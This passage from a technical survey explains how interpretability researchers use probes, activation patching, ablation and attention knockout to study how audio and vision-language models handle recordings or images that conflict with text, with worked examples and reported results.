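| 6 | 16.7% | 20% | 50% | 5/6 |
| 7 | 14.3% | 16.7% | 50% | 6/7 |
| 20 | 5% | 5.3% | 50% | 19/20 |

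An even mix is therefore right for two options and wrong for six, where it lets a probe score 50% by repeating the text.

The four tasks that Gao and colleagues used differ a lot in how easily a probe could get the right answer by reversing the text. The general audio questions have yes-or-no answers and the ALME questions have two options, so both are fully exposed to this problem. The vocal-sound task has six labels and the emotion task has seven. Gao and colleagues ran their probes on the vocal sounds, where reversing the text would score about 20% if the false labels were random. The probe trained on conflict runs scored about 89%. Having more labels would not help if each true label were always paired with its own false one. If every clip of throat clearing came with the claim that it was a sigh, and no other clip did, a probe could identify throat clearing from the word "sigh" alone.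 *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* avoids this by drawing each false caption at random from all the other classes.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a linear probe can use other features even when the features of the property itself are enough for 100% accuracy. Training pushes the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If another feature also separates those examples correctly, giving it a little weight moves the boundary further away, so the trained probe uses it even though it adds nothing to accuracy. A probe trained only on contradictions will therefore tend to mix sound and reversed text, even when the sound alone would be enough.

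The best protection is to make the two answers independent in the training data. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, did this for sentences such as "the boy with the keys", where a probe for the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") could pick up the number of the nearer noun ("keys") instead. They trained on a random subset of the data in which the two numbers were unrelated. In a dataset made up entirely of two-way contradictions, the two answers always differ, so no such subset exists and its users must create items in which the answers agree.

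When retraining is impractical, items where the sound and text agree are still a good test of a probe. A probe that outputs the opposite of what the text indicates scores 100% on conflicting items and 0% on agreeing ones, while a probe that decodes the sound does well on both.

### Which positions the probe reads

Some researchers average the states over many positions before training a probe. Chen and colleagues average over all the patches of an image, which suits their question of what the encoder represents anywhere in the picture. When information conflicts, however, averaging over the whole prompt mixes the positions that hold the recording with the one position from which the model answers.

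Suppose a prompt has 100 positions, 80 of which hold the recording. A continuous alarm raises some coordinate by 1 at each of those 80 positions but changes nothing at the answer position. The coordinate's average over all positions then rises by 0.8, which a linear probe can easily detect, although the evidence never reached the answer position. Averaging can also hide evidence. If the alarm raised the coordinate by 1 only at the answer position, the average would rise by 0.01, and noise from the other 99 positions could mask it.

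When the recording comes before the description, a probe of only the recording's positions can't show how the model handles the conflict. The causal mask prevents those positions from attending to the description, so their states and the probe's score are the same with or without it. To trace the evidence to the answer, researchers need separate probes for the recording's positions, the description's positions and the answer position.

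### What a score shows

With these controls in place, a score above the text-only baseline shows that the probe can extract the recording's answer from this layer and position. The information has therefore not been lost there, but later components may or may not use it. Zhou and colleagues make the same distinction for counts, which their probes could often read in middle layers where the counts had little effect on the output.

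A score at the baseline is harder to interpret. The evidence may be at another position or layer, or in a form that the probe cannot read, or the probe may have had too little training data. Only 53 of the images in Zhou and colleagues' training pool showed nine objects, so a probe's failure to recognise nine would be weak evidence about the model. A null result is more convincing if the same kind of probe, trained on the same number of examples, succeeds at an earlier layer or in runs without the contradictory text, and if nonlinear probes also fail. Even then, it shows only that the evidence is lost to the probes that the researchers tried.

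On yes-or-no questions, a nonlinear probe can recover the recording's answer even if the model's state never represents that answer directly. If the state encodes the text's answer and, separately, whether the text and recording agree, the probe can compute the recording's answer from the two. The state still contains information about the recording, since whether the inputs agree depends on both of them, but the model's later layers may be unable to use that information in this form.

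### From presence to use

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tried to find out whether a model uses what a probe can read. They removed the property from the states, let the model continue, and measured how much its performance fell. To remove it, they trained a linear probe with weights $w$ and deleted the part of every state that lies along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

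They then trained a new probe on what remained, deleted its direction too, and continued until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. (With more than two labels, each round removes several directions.)

In BERT's last layer, a probe detected whether a word begins a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, while always guessing the most common label would score 59.3%. Yet removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing information about fine-grained parts of speech cut it from 94.1% to 12.3%. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removing the property harmed word prediction. When the word was hidden from BERT, removing phrase boundaries did the most harm in the middle layers, so a property that matters little at one layer may matter at another.

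Any large change to the states can hurt a model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed equal numbers of random directions. For parts of speech, word prediction accuracy was 56.5% after random removal, well above the 12.3% after targeted removal. The comparison is much less clear for grammatical relations between words, where the method deleted 738 of the 768 directions. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but random deletion also lowered it to 12.3%.

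Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these experiments and found that random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion in two of them, including the one on parts of speech. They then used a gentler method that deletes one direction per label, based on the difference between the average states. With this method, removing parts of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy to 65.4%, while random deletion left it at 93.9%. BERT seems to use parts of speech, but much of the original drop probably came from damage to other information.

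Kumar and colleagues raise a more basic objection: if a probe relies partly on correlated features, deleting its directions deletes those features too. This could badly mislead researchers studying two-way conflicts. A probe trained to detect the recording's answer may instead have learned to detect the text's answer and invert it. Deleting its direction would then weaken the text's influence, and the model might switch to the recording's answer. The researcher would wrongly credit the change to the removal of evidence about the sound.

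Removal can also be incomplete. The method of Elazar and colleagues deletes only what a linear probe can recover, and they found that later layers sometimes made the deleted property recoverable again. In a conflict, the model already answers from the text, so deleting the recording's evidence should not change the answer. Any effect would appear in the margin, which should become more negative if the evidence still had some influence.

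Changing a property may work better than removing it. Canby and colleagues compared the two approaches by editing BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. They scored each method on how fully it changed the subject's number and how little it changed the nearby noun. Methods that switched singular to plural were far more reliable than methods that erased the distinction, although no method was reliable at every layer. For the alarm, this would mean editing the network's states for a continuous alarm to resemble those for an interrupted one, then measuring how far the margin moves. Activation patching makes this kind of change without a probe by copying in a state from a run on a different input.

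## Patching, ablation and attention knockout

Activation patching tests whether later layers respond to what a state contains. Two related interventions are ablation, which replaces a component's output with zeros or an average, and attention knockout, which prevents some positions from attending to others.

### How a patch works

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the run that supplies the state the source and the run that receives it the destination. In the alarm example, a researcher could take these steps:

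1. Run the model on the recording with a neutral text in place of the false description, and save the state at one layer and position. This is the source run.
2. Run the model on the recording with the false description. This is the destination run.
3. In the destination run, replace the state at the same layer and position with the saved one, and let the remaining layers continue from there.
4. Measure the margin and compare it with the margins of the two unpatched runs.

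The neutral text should have the same number of tokens as the description, so the positions line up. The state can be the whole residual stream at a position, or the output of a single attention head or feed-forward network.

The usual score for a patch is the share of the lost margin that it recovers:

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{conflict}}}{M_{\text{neutral}} - M_{\text{conflict}}}$$

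Suppose the margin is −2 with the false description and +1 with the neutral text. A patch that raises it to −0.5 recovers 1.5 of the 3 lost points, so $R = 0.5$, although the model still answers "no". A value of 1 means full recovery, and a negative value means the patch pushed the model further towards the false description. The score is unreliable when the two unpatched margins are close together. If they were −2 and −1.9, a shift of 0.1 would count as full recovery.

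A patch can also raise the margin by damaging the model. Damage tends to flatten the scores, which lowers the leading answer's score most, and in a conflict the leading answer is the one from the text. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers' scores separately. They still prefer the margin to probabilities, because adding 2 to an answer's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. The choice between margin and probability can change which positions look important. When *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL during factual recall, the last token of the subject looked much more important when measured by probability than by margin.

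### Patching in both directions

Copying a state from the neutral run into the conflict run tests whether that state is enough to restore the recording's answer. The reverse copy tests whether the original state is necessary for that answer in the neutral run.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose the model answers "yes" only if two attention heads both register a continuous alarm. Restoring one head in the conflict run then doesn't restore the answer, but spoiling either head in the neutral run changes it. If one head is enough, restoring either head restores the answer, and spoiling only one has no effect. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often claim a successful patch identifies *the* mechanism, when patching other components might have restored the answer equally well.

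*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* tested models on pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked for either the colour in the picture or the object's usual colour. It then copied the outputs of single important attention heads from one run into the other. Copying from the picture-colour run into the usual-colour run changed the answer in 26.9 to 74.0% of cases, depending on the model. Copying in the opposite direction changed it in at most 2.6% of cases.

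### Ablation

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average over many inputs. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different input, which makes it a form of patching. Ablation can show that an answer depended on a component. In the strawberry experiments, zeroing all the important heads at once changed 68 to 96% of the answers about usual colours but only 0.8 to 7.5% of the answers about the picture.

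Zero has no special meaning inside a network, and setting activations to zero can produce odd results. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that zeroing a head in the last layer of a small model sometimes raised the score of the correct answer, even though the head had been supporting it. This happened because removing the head's output shortened the vector entering the final rescaling step, which then amplified everything that remained. For example, if the head contributes 0.2 to the answer's score of 15, and removing it makes the rescaling 2% stronger, the new score is $14.8 \times 1.02 \approx 15.1$.

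### Attention knockout

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) introduced attention knockout to trace how information moves between positions. The method stops position $i$ from attending to position $j$ by setting the mask entry $M_{ij}$ to minus infinity in every head, over a window of neighbouring layers. The paper tested it on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". In the middle and upper layers, blocking the last position from attending to the subject lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from attending to the rest of the prompt lowered the probability by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers.

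In the alarm example, a researcher could block the answer position from attending to the description. If the model still answers "no", the description may have reached the answer position through the words of the question, which can also attend to it. If the model switches to "yes", the description probably had a direct effect, but the knockout also increases attention to the recording, because the attention that went to the description is redistributed across the remaining positions. A head that gave 60% of its attention to the description, 10% to the recording and 30% to everything else will now give the recording 25%.

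Some of the effect of a knockout may also come from the disruption itself. To control for this, *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which studies how models choose between named options, blocks other kinds of connection in the same layers.

### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every state. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, each at every position, so a full search is expensive. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient:

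$$M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{conflict}} \approx (h_{\text{neutral}} - h_{\text{conflict}}) \cdot \nabla_h M$$

Here $h$ is the state the researcher would replace, and $\nabla_h M$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to that state in the conflict run. The method needs one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass.

Attribution patching assumes that the margin changes linearly between the two states, an assumption that can fail badly in a conflict. If a head gives 99.9% of its attention to the description, a small change in its query hardly affects the weights, so the gradient is close to zero even though replacing the whole query might move all of the attention to the recording. Attribution patching is therefore best for narrowing down candidates that the researcher then patches exactly.

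### Which question each intervention answers

In the earlier worked example, deleting the text showed what the model would do without it, and flipping the recording showed whether it still had any influence during the conflict. We can answer other questions by copying the model's internal states.

Copying a state *out* of the conflict run shows whether that state carries evidence that later layers can use. The destination run should contain neither the recording nor the description; it could use silence and neutral text, for example. A single copy is hard to interpret because the state may also carry the text's "no". It is better to copy the answer-position state from two runs with the same description but different recordings, one continuous and one interrupted. If the two copies produce different margins, usable evidence from the recording had reached the answer position by that layer.

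If the recording comes before the description, a researcher learns little from the same test at the recording's positions, because the description cannot affect them. Copying out all the states at those positions amounts to deleting the text.

Copying a state into the conflict run supplies the answer from another run. In the worked example, the outweighed, counteracted and overwritten models all have a margin of +1 in the run without the text. Copying the last-layer state at the answer position from that run into the conflict run therefore gives $R = 1$ for all three, even though the overwritten model's own state in the conflict run contains nothing about the recording.

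### Very early and very late patches

Before the first layer, the state at a position is the vector for its token, so patching every position where two prompts differ is the same as changing the prompt. After the last layer, copying the state at the answer position replaces the output, so $R$ is 1 in any model. Copying a last-layer state at any other position has no effect, because no later layer uses it.

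The answer position usually holds the same token in both prompts, so patching it before the first layer gives $R = 0$. Recovery at this position must therefore rise from 0 to 1 somewhere in the network, and only the layer at which it rises is informative.

In *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, Chen, Huang and Lee (2026) replaced recordings with silence, which removed the sound but kept the number of audio tokens, and then copied in states from the run with sound. When they patched all the text positions in one layer at a time, recovery in two Qwen models stayed near zero until roughly the last third of the network. In two DeSTA models it rose gradually and levelled off after about layer 15, and in Voxtral it rose earlier. These differences are some evidence of when each model uses sound. Recovery was highest at the last position of the prompt, which they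 call a bottleneck, but any model of this design would show that in its final layers.

### Redefining familiar words

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) used patching to study conflicts between a word's usual meaning and a definition in the prompt. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The definition supports "forest", while the usual meaning supports "hospital". A neutral version replaces both uses of "doctor" with a word that has weaker associations, such as "class". In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the margin of "forest" over "hospital" was 16.78 in the neutral version and 8.03 with "doctor", so the usual meaning weakened the definition's advantage without reversing it.

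Wang's patching experiments used antonyms, such as a rule that "small" means "big", with "tiny" as the competing answer. They covered five models with one to two billion parameters and only items on which the conflict had lowered the margin. Wang copied residual-stream states from the neutral run at up to three positions: the word being defined, its new meaning, and the defined word where the question repeats it. In a control, the state for the new meaning came from a different item.

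| Model | Layer | Recovery, all three positions | Recovery, best two positions | Recovery, new meaning from another item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | −4.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 15 | 0.92 | 0.59 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 1.05 | 0.69 | −0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 3 | 1.04 | 0.68 | −2.43 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 1.06 | 0.87 | −1.14 |

The best pair was always the two occurrences of the defined word, the only positions where the prompts differ. Wang patched three of the models at layer 2 or 3, which Wang acknowledges is close to editing the prompt. The results at layers 12 and 15 are more informative about the network's internal processing.

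The third position holds the same word, "big", in both prompts, so its state differs only because the preceding words differ. Adding this state improved recovery in every model, and taking it from another item reduced recovery in all 142 cases that Wang tested. However, the other item usually had a different new meaning, so the control may have inserted "cold" where the prompt said "big", which would very likely reduce support for "big". A fairer control would use another item with the same new meaning, as Wang also recommends.

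Wang's separate scores for the two answers show why the margin between them is not enough on its own. In Gemma-2-2B, the successful patch lowered the competing answer by 3.72 and raised the definition's answer by 0.17. The control patch failed because it lowered the definition's answer by 8.04, more than the 6.02 by which it lowered the competing answer. It would still have looked better than the successful patch if only the competing answer had been measured.

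The successful patch in Gemma-2-2B seems to have reversed outweighing, in which the usual meaning had added support to its own answer and taken almost none from the definition's answer. This is only suggestive, because the patch copied in states from outside the conflict. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, both answers also lost a lot of support (6.97 for the definition's answer and 11.05 for its competitor). A direct test would change the definition while keeping the familiar word, and compare the effect with that of the same change in the neutral prompt.

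### States that the model never produces

A patch can put the network into a state that no real input would cause. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose a model's normal states fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ lie on its edge. Copying the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ into $(r, 0)$ produces $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the origin and so outside the disc.

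A patched state that the model would not normally produce is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part. It is misleading if it activates a pathway that the model does not normally use, because the patch may then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Copying a whole state from a real run avoids this problem at the patched position, but the combination of that state with those at other positions may still be new.

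The risk is greater when researchers patch only one direction within a state, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They built a tiny network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes its output as

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The output is always $x$, and it comes entirely from $h_3$. The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

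If we run the network on 1 and patch in the state from a run on 3, but only along the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, the hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(2, 1, 1)$ and the output becomes $2 \cdot 1 + 1 = 3$. This matches the output of the run on 3, even though the third hidden value, the one the network actually uses, is unchanged. The output changed because the difference in $h_1$ between the two runs caused the patch to activate $h_2$.

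Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to choose the right name to complete sentences about two people, and each patch aimed to make it prefer the wrong name. Patching a whole feed-forward layer strengthened the preference for the right name by 8%, while patching a single direction in that layer reduced it by 46.7%. Such a large effect from part of a state is suspicious when patching the whole state doesn't reduce the preference at all. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the effect dropped to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, as its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

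Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted dormant pathways in four language models so that they would know which interventions relied on them. On a task about pronouns, successful patches that used a planted pathway tended to lie closer to the model's normal states than other successful patches did, so checking that a patched state looks normal would not have detected them. When Liu and Chen trained a direction to change the answer, 81 to 100% of its successes on this task relied mainly on the three kinds of planted pathway that were easiest to detect.

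The results were more reassuring in the unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual units behaving abnormally. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, but only for trained directions that Liu and Chen had kept away from the part of the state known to carry the answer. Their check can miss pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range. When studying conflicting information, it is safest to start with whole states and to distrust any direction trained to flip the answer until it passes a test like the one in GPT-2 Small.

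### Later layers that compensate

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant because later layers can compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts. A later attention layer often increased its contribution to the answer. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, this and other downstream changes restored about 70% of the score the answer had lost.

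Rushing and Nanda found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct answer's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, so later components have made up the other 0.3. The amount made up varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed.

When information conflicts, a researcher might ablate a head that carries the description's "no", see no change in the answer, and wrongly conclude that the head was irrelevant. Measuring the head's direct contribution to the margin and ablating several heads at once both reduce this risk.

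McGrath and colleagues also found that some late feed-forward layers lower the score of the leading answer, even on prompts with no contradiction. A late drop in the score of "yes" is therefore weak evidence that text inhibits sound, unless the drop is larger when the text is present.

### Matching the tests to the six cases

Researchers can identify outweighing, and usually counteraction, by flipping the recording once with the text present and once without it. To identify the other cases, they also need probes, with the controls for reversed text described earlier.

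Some results fit more than one explanation. If the text reduces the recording's influence to zero, the flips look the same as for overwriting, but a probe at the answer position still succeeds. Partial overwriting can look like counteraction because the margin still moves a little. To check for partial overwriting, a researcher can block the affected position from attending to the text and see whether the probe's score there recovers.

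| Case | Flip the recording with the text present | Flip the recording without the text | Probes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never encoded | Not needed | Margin does not move | Fails on the projector's output, succeeds on the recording or an early encoder layer |
| Overwritten | Margin does not move | Margin moves | In the conflict run, succeeds at some position in an early layer and fails there in later layers |
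| Not passed on | Margin does not move | Margin moves only if the text was blocking the fact | In the conflict run, succeeds at the recording's positions and fails at the answer position in every layer |
| Unreadable | Not needed | Margin does not move | In the conflict run, succeeds at the answer position |
| Outweighed | Margin moves | Margin moves about as far | None |
| Counteracted | Margin moves | Margin moves much further | None, unless partial overwriting is plausible |

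## Losses in the encoder and signals the language model cannot read

A model can answer a question about a recording wrongly even when nothing contradicts the recording. The encoder or projector may have dropped the relevant fact, or the language model may have received it in a form it never learned to use. If such a model is then given a false description and repeats it, the description did not override the recording, because the recording was already not influencing the answer.

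### Testing one input alone

Researchers can screen for this by testing a model on the recording alone, as Banerjee and colleagues did with six audio models. If the model's accuracy is at chance, answers that follow the text when the text and recording conflict are not evidence that it suppressed the audio.

Whether a model passes can depend on how its answers are scored. SALMONN-13B seemed to identify the speaker correctly in 60.0% of cases, but that score left out the responses that matched neither option, about a fifth of the total. When Banerjee and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the two options, its accuracy was 45.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so they excluded the model from that category.

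A pass can also mean very little. SALMONN passed on emotion with 15.0%, against 12.5% for guessing. Suppose a model recognises the answer in a share $k$ of recordings and guesses on the rest. If guessing succeeds with probability $g$, accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)g$, so

$$k = \frac{a - g}{1 - g}$$

For SALMONN this gives about 0.03. By this estimate, the sound could have competed with the text in only about 3% of recordings, and most of the model's correct answers were guesses.

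A model that fails on an input may succeed with a different prompt. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DecoyCount*, asked models to count objects in 1,586 photographs that contained misleading decoys. Even frontier models scored below 50%, but adding a cue towards the intended way of counting raised accuracy by 12.1 to 22.1 percentage points.

### What image projectors lose

*Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured what changes between the encoder and the language model by comparing each image's vectors before and after the projector in three vision-language models.

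For their first measure, they found the $k$ images most similar to each image according to the encoder's vectors, did the same with the projector's output, and calculated the share of these nearest neighbours that appeared in both lists. They also tested whether the vectors could retrieve photographs of the same bird species, measuring recall as the share of photographs for which at least one of the five nearest neighbours showed the right species.

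| Model | Numbers per image, before and after the projector | Neighbours kept | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 589,824 and 2,359,296 | 40% | 21.82% | 17.22% |
| Idefics2 | 663,552 and 262,144 | 39% | 30.81% | 25.28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 737,280 and 516,096 | 8% | 11.74% | 26.44% |

A change in neighbours does not necessarily mean that information was lost. In Qwen2.5-VL, the projector replaced almost all of the neighbours, yet retrieval performance more than doubled. The projector can't have added information about the birds, so it must have made existing information easier to use. Retrieval got worse in the other two models, which could mean that their projectors lost details or arranged them less conveniently for this kind of search.

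The second measure comes closer to measuring loss. Li and colleagues trained a separate network to rebuild the encoder's vectors from the projector's output, patch by patch. On photographs taken by blind and low-vision people, LLaVA answered questions less accurately when the patches that contained the answer were hard to rebuild, but not when irrelevant patches were. For example, when asked "What is the fifth number?", LLaVA answered "18" instead of 8. Patches showing the 8 were among the ten that the network rebuilt worst.

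The correlation held for LLaVA and Idefics2 but not for Qwen2.5-VL. The average error on one set of photographs was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. Li and colleagues had scaled the vectors by their mean and standard deviation, so a network that always output the average vector would get an error of roughly 1. Qwen's error may therefore mean that its rebuilding network failed to learn, rather than that its projector loses the most information. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations. In their own comparison for LLaVA, switching from a simple network to a transformer raised the error from 0.050 to 0.237 on the same images, which suggests that the choice of rebuilding network can raise the error. The networks for Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL were both transformers.

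### Visual details that survive but go unused

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) found failures that a lossy projector could not explain. They paired four image encoders with the same language model and left the encoders unchanged. In one task, a dot marks a point in one picture, and the model must choose which of four dots marks the same point in a second picture. Comparing the vectors from the encoder DINOv2 directly gave the right answer 81.9% of the time. The full model was right 17.0% of the time, less often than when it received a blank image (25.1%).

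The same comparison of vectors generally kept working after the projector and through the layers of the language model. The exceptions were mostly in the last layer, where accuracy with DINOv2 fell sharply on art style and on matching parts by function. Fu and colleagues then trained the encoder, the projector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, with the same number of adjustable weights each time, and found that training the language model helped most.

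The direct comparison has an advantage, however, because the researchers supply the positions of the dots, while the full model has to find the dots and do the comparison itself. Some of the full model's errors may therefore come from failing at those steps, even if it can use the visual details. Training the language model increased its attention to the dots, which fits this explanation. For ordinary visual questions, by contrast, *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that deeper layers often attend to the right part of the image even when the model answers wrongly.

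A probe that fails at the encoder can be just as misleading. In their work on the typical colours of objects, Chen and colleagues compared image encoders before and after training as part of a vision-language model. In two of the three pairs, training made object identity and typical colour harder for a linear probe to read from the encoder, but both became readable again at later stages. In mPLUG-Owl, most of the recovery in object identity happened at the projector. Since a later stage can't recreate information about the image that an earlier one deleted, the encoder must still have held it in a form that the linear probe missed.

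Language models can also make up for some weaknesses in an encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) blocked some of the processing that shares information between image patches and found that the language model largely recovered the lost performance.

### A decoder built for another signal

Billa's theory of mismatched decoding tries to explain why some information survives but isn't used. In communication theory, a decoder works out a message from a signal by scoring the possible messages. It is mismatched if its scoring rule was made for a different kind of signal. On this view, a language model trained mostly on text is a mismatched decoder for sound and images.

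Let $S$ be a property such as the speaker's emotion, and $Z$ the vectors that the language model receives. Billa defines the accessibility gap as

$$\Delta(S) = I(Z;S) - \mathrm{GMI}(S \mid q)$$

The first term is the information present. The second, generalized mutual information, is the information that the model can extract with its fixed rule $q$ for assigning probabilities. It resembles usable information, except that the reader is this one rule and not the best rule in a family. Leaving out the prompt, we can write it as

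$$\mathrm{GMI} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(s \mid z) - \log \mathbb{E}_{z'}\, q(s \mid z')\big]$$

where $s$ is the correct answer, $z$ comes from the actual recording and $z'$ from a randomly chosen one. The formula measures how much the actual recording raises the correct answer's score.

Suppose half of the speakers are angry and half are calm, and the vectors reveal which emotion each speaker has, so $I(Z;S)$ is one bit. If the model gives the correct emotion a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, its average probability for each emotion across all recordings is 0.5. The model then extracts $\log_2(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.85$ bits, and the gap is 0.15 bits. If it gives "calm" a probability of 0.9 for every recording, it extracts nothing, and the gap is the full bit.

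(The formula in Billa's appendix draws the random recordings only from those with the same correct answer. By Jensen's inequality, that version can never be greater than zero. The version above follows the description in words, which compares the actual input with random alternatives.)

The theory's main theorem limits how far this quantity can differ between text and another modality:

$$\lvert \mathrm{GMI}_{\text{modality}} - \mathrm{GMI}_{\text{text}} \rvert \le (1 + e^{LD})\, L\, W$$

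$W$ is the average distance the sound or image vectors would have to move for their distribution to match that of the text vectors. $L$ is the most the log-probability of an answer can change when a vector moves one unit. $D$ is the diameter of the region the vectors occupy. The theorem assumes that text and the other modality come with the same prompts and target words.

The theorem guarantees that a model will extract nearly as much from sound as from text if it reacts smoothly to its input and the sound resembles text. This guarantee does not cover dissimilar sound, which may or may not cause a loss.

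For real models, the bound guarantees almost nothing. Billa acknowledges that it is loose when the mismatch is large, as does *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a survey of information theory in multimodal learning. But even at the smallest value of $L \cdot W$ in the study, 13.4 for LLaVA, the theorem permits a difference of at least 26.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), because the first factor is always at least 2. That is more than the information in a choice among six emotions, which is at most 1.8 nats, or among all 32,000 tokens in LLaVA's vocabulary, which is at most 10.4.

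Billa still uses the product $L \cdot W$ to rank models by how badly they fail, but the results do not support this ranking either. Ultravox has a product of 162 and Qwen2-Audio 19.1 on the same recordings, but information about the speaker falls far more in Qwen2-Audio. (The largest fall is in Ultravox according to the paper's text, but in Qwen2-Audio according to its tables.) The theory is more useful for describing a possible failure than for predicting its size, and support for it depends on the experiments.

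### Probes at four points

Billa trained linear probes on two speech models and three image models. The probes read the states at the encoder's output, the projector's output, layer 16 of the language model and its last layer, averaged over positions. None of the inputs contained a conflict. The results for speech were:

| Model and property | Chance | Encoder | Projector | Layer 16 | Last layer |
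|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox, word spoken | 2% | 42.2% | 27.9% | 57.0% | 53.5% |
| Ultravox, speaker (40 readers) | 2.5% | 72.1% | 60.5% | 62.8% | 55.6% |
| Ultravox, speaker (91 actors) | 1.1% | 50.8% | 19.6% | 20.4% | 13.7% |
| Ultravox, emotion | 16.7% | 67.9% | 62.1% | 60.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio, word spoken | 2% | 27.0% | 24.2% | 50.6% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio, speaker (40 readers) | 2.5% | 98.0% | 96.1% | 66.5% | 58.9% |
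| Qwen2-Audio, speaker (91 actors) | 1.1% | 88.0% | 81.6% | 72.5% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio, emotion | 16.7% | 86.6% | 87.4% | 88.0% | 87.7% |

From the projector to the last layer, probe accuracy for words rose by a relative 92% in Ultravox and 95% in Qwen2-Audio, while accuracy for identifying which of 40 readers was speaking fell by 8% and 39%. The probe on Ultravox's last layer still identified the reader 22 times as often as chance. Billa concludes that the language model preserves information such as speaker identity but amplifies mainly what is needed for text.

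Qwen2-Audio's last layer loses a large part of the speaker information that a linear probe could read, but that information might survive in a form that only a nonlinear probe could read. Billa did not test for this. Averaging may also exaggerate the fall in accuracy, because the average inside the language model includes the words of the prompt. For Ultravox, restricting the average to the recording's positions changed accuracy by at most 2.1 points, but there is no such check for Qwen2-Audio, where the fall is largest.

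Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on the 40 readers had already fallen from 96.1% to 66.5% by layer 16, early enough to affect the answer. A loss in the last layer alone would hardly matter at the recording's own positions, since no later layer uses them. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports a similar decline in image models, where information about object outlines builds up through the first two thirds of the language model and then drops steeply.

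The largest loss in Ultravox happens in the projector, before the language model. Accuracy in identifying the 91 actors fell from 50.8% to 19.6% in the projector, then to 13.7% in the language model. This contrasts with Billa's explanation that these models fail because of decoding rather than encoding.

### Directions that text hardly uses

Billa next looked at how the projector's output varies. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For each direction $u_k$, the alignment score compares the variance of text vectors with that of sound or image vectors:

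$$\rho_k = \frac{u_k^{\top} \Sigma_T\, u_k}{\lambda_k}$$

The numerator is the variance of text along the direction, calculated from the covariance matrix $\Sigma_T$ of the text vectors, and $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the other modality. A direction with a score below 0.5 is classed as modality-specific, meaning that text varies much less along it than sound or images do.

In Ultravox, 11 of the 100 main directions were modality-specific, and they held 63.6% of the variance in the projector's output. By the last layer their share was less than 1%, because the variance along the text-like directions had grown about 150-fold while their own had not shrunk.

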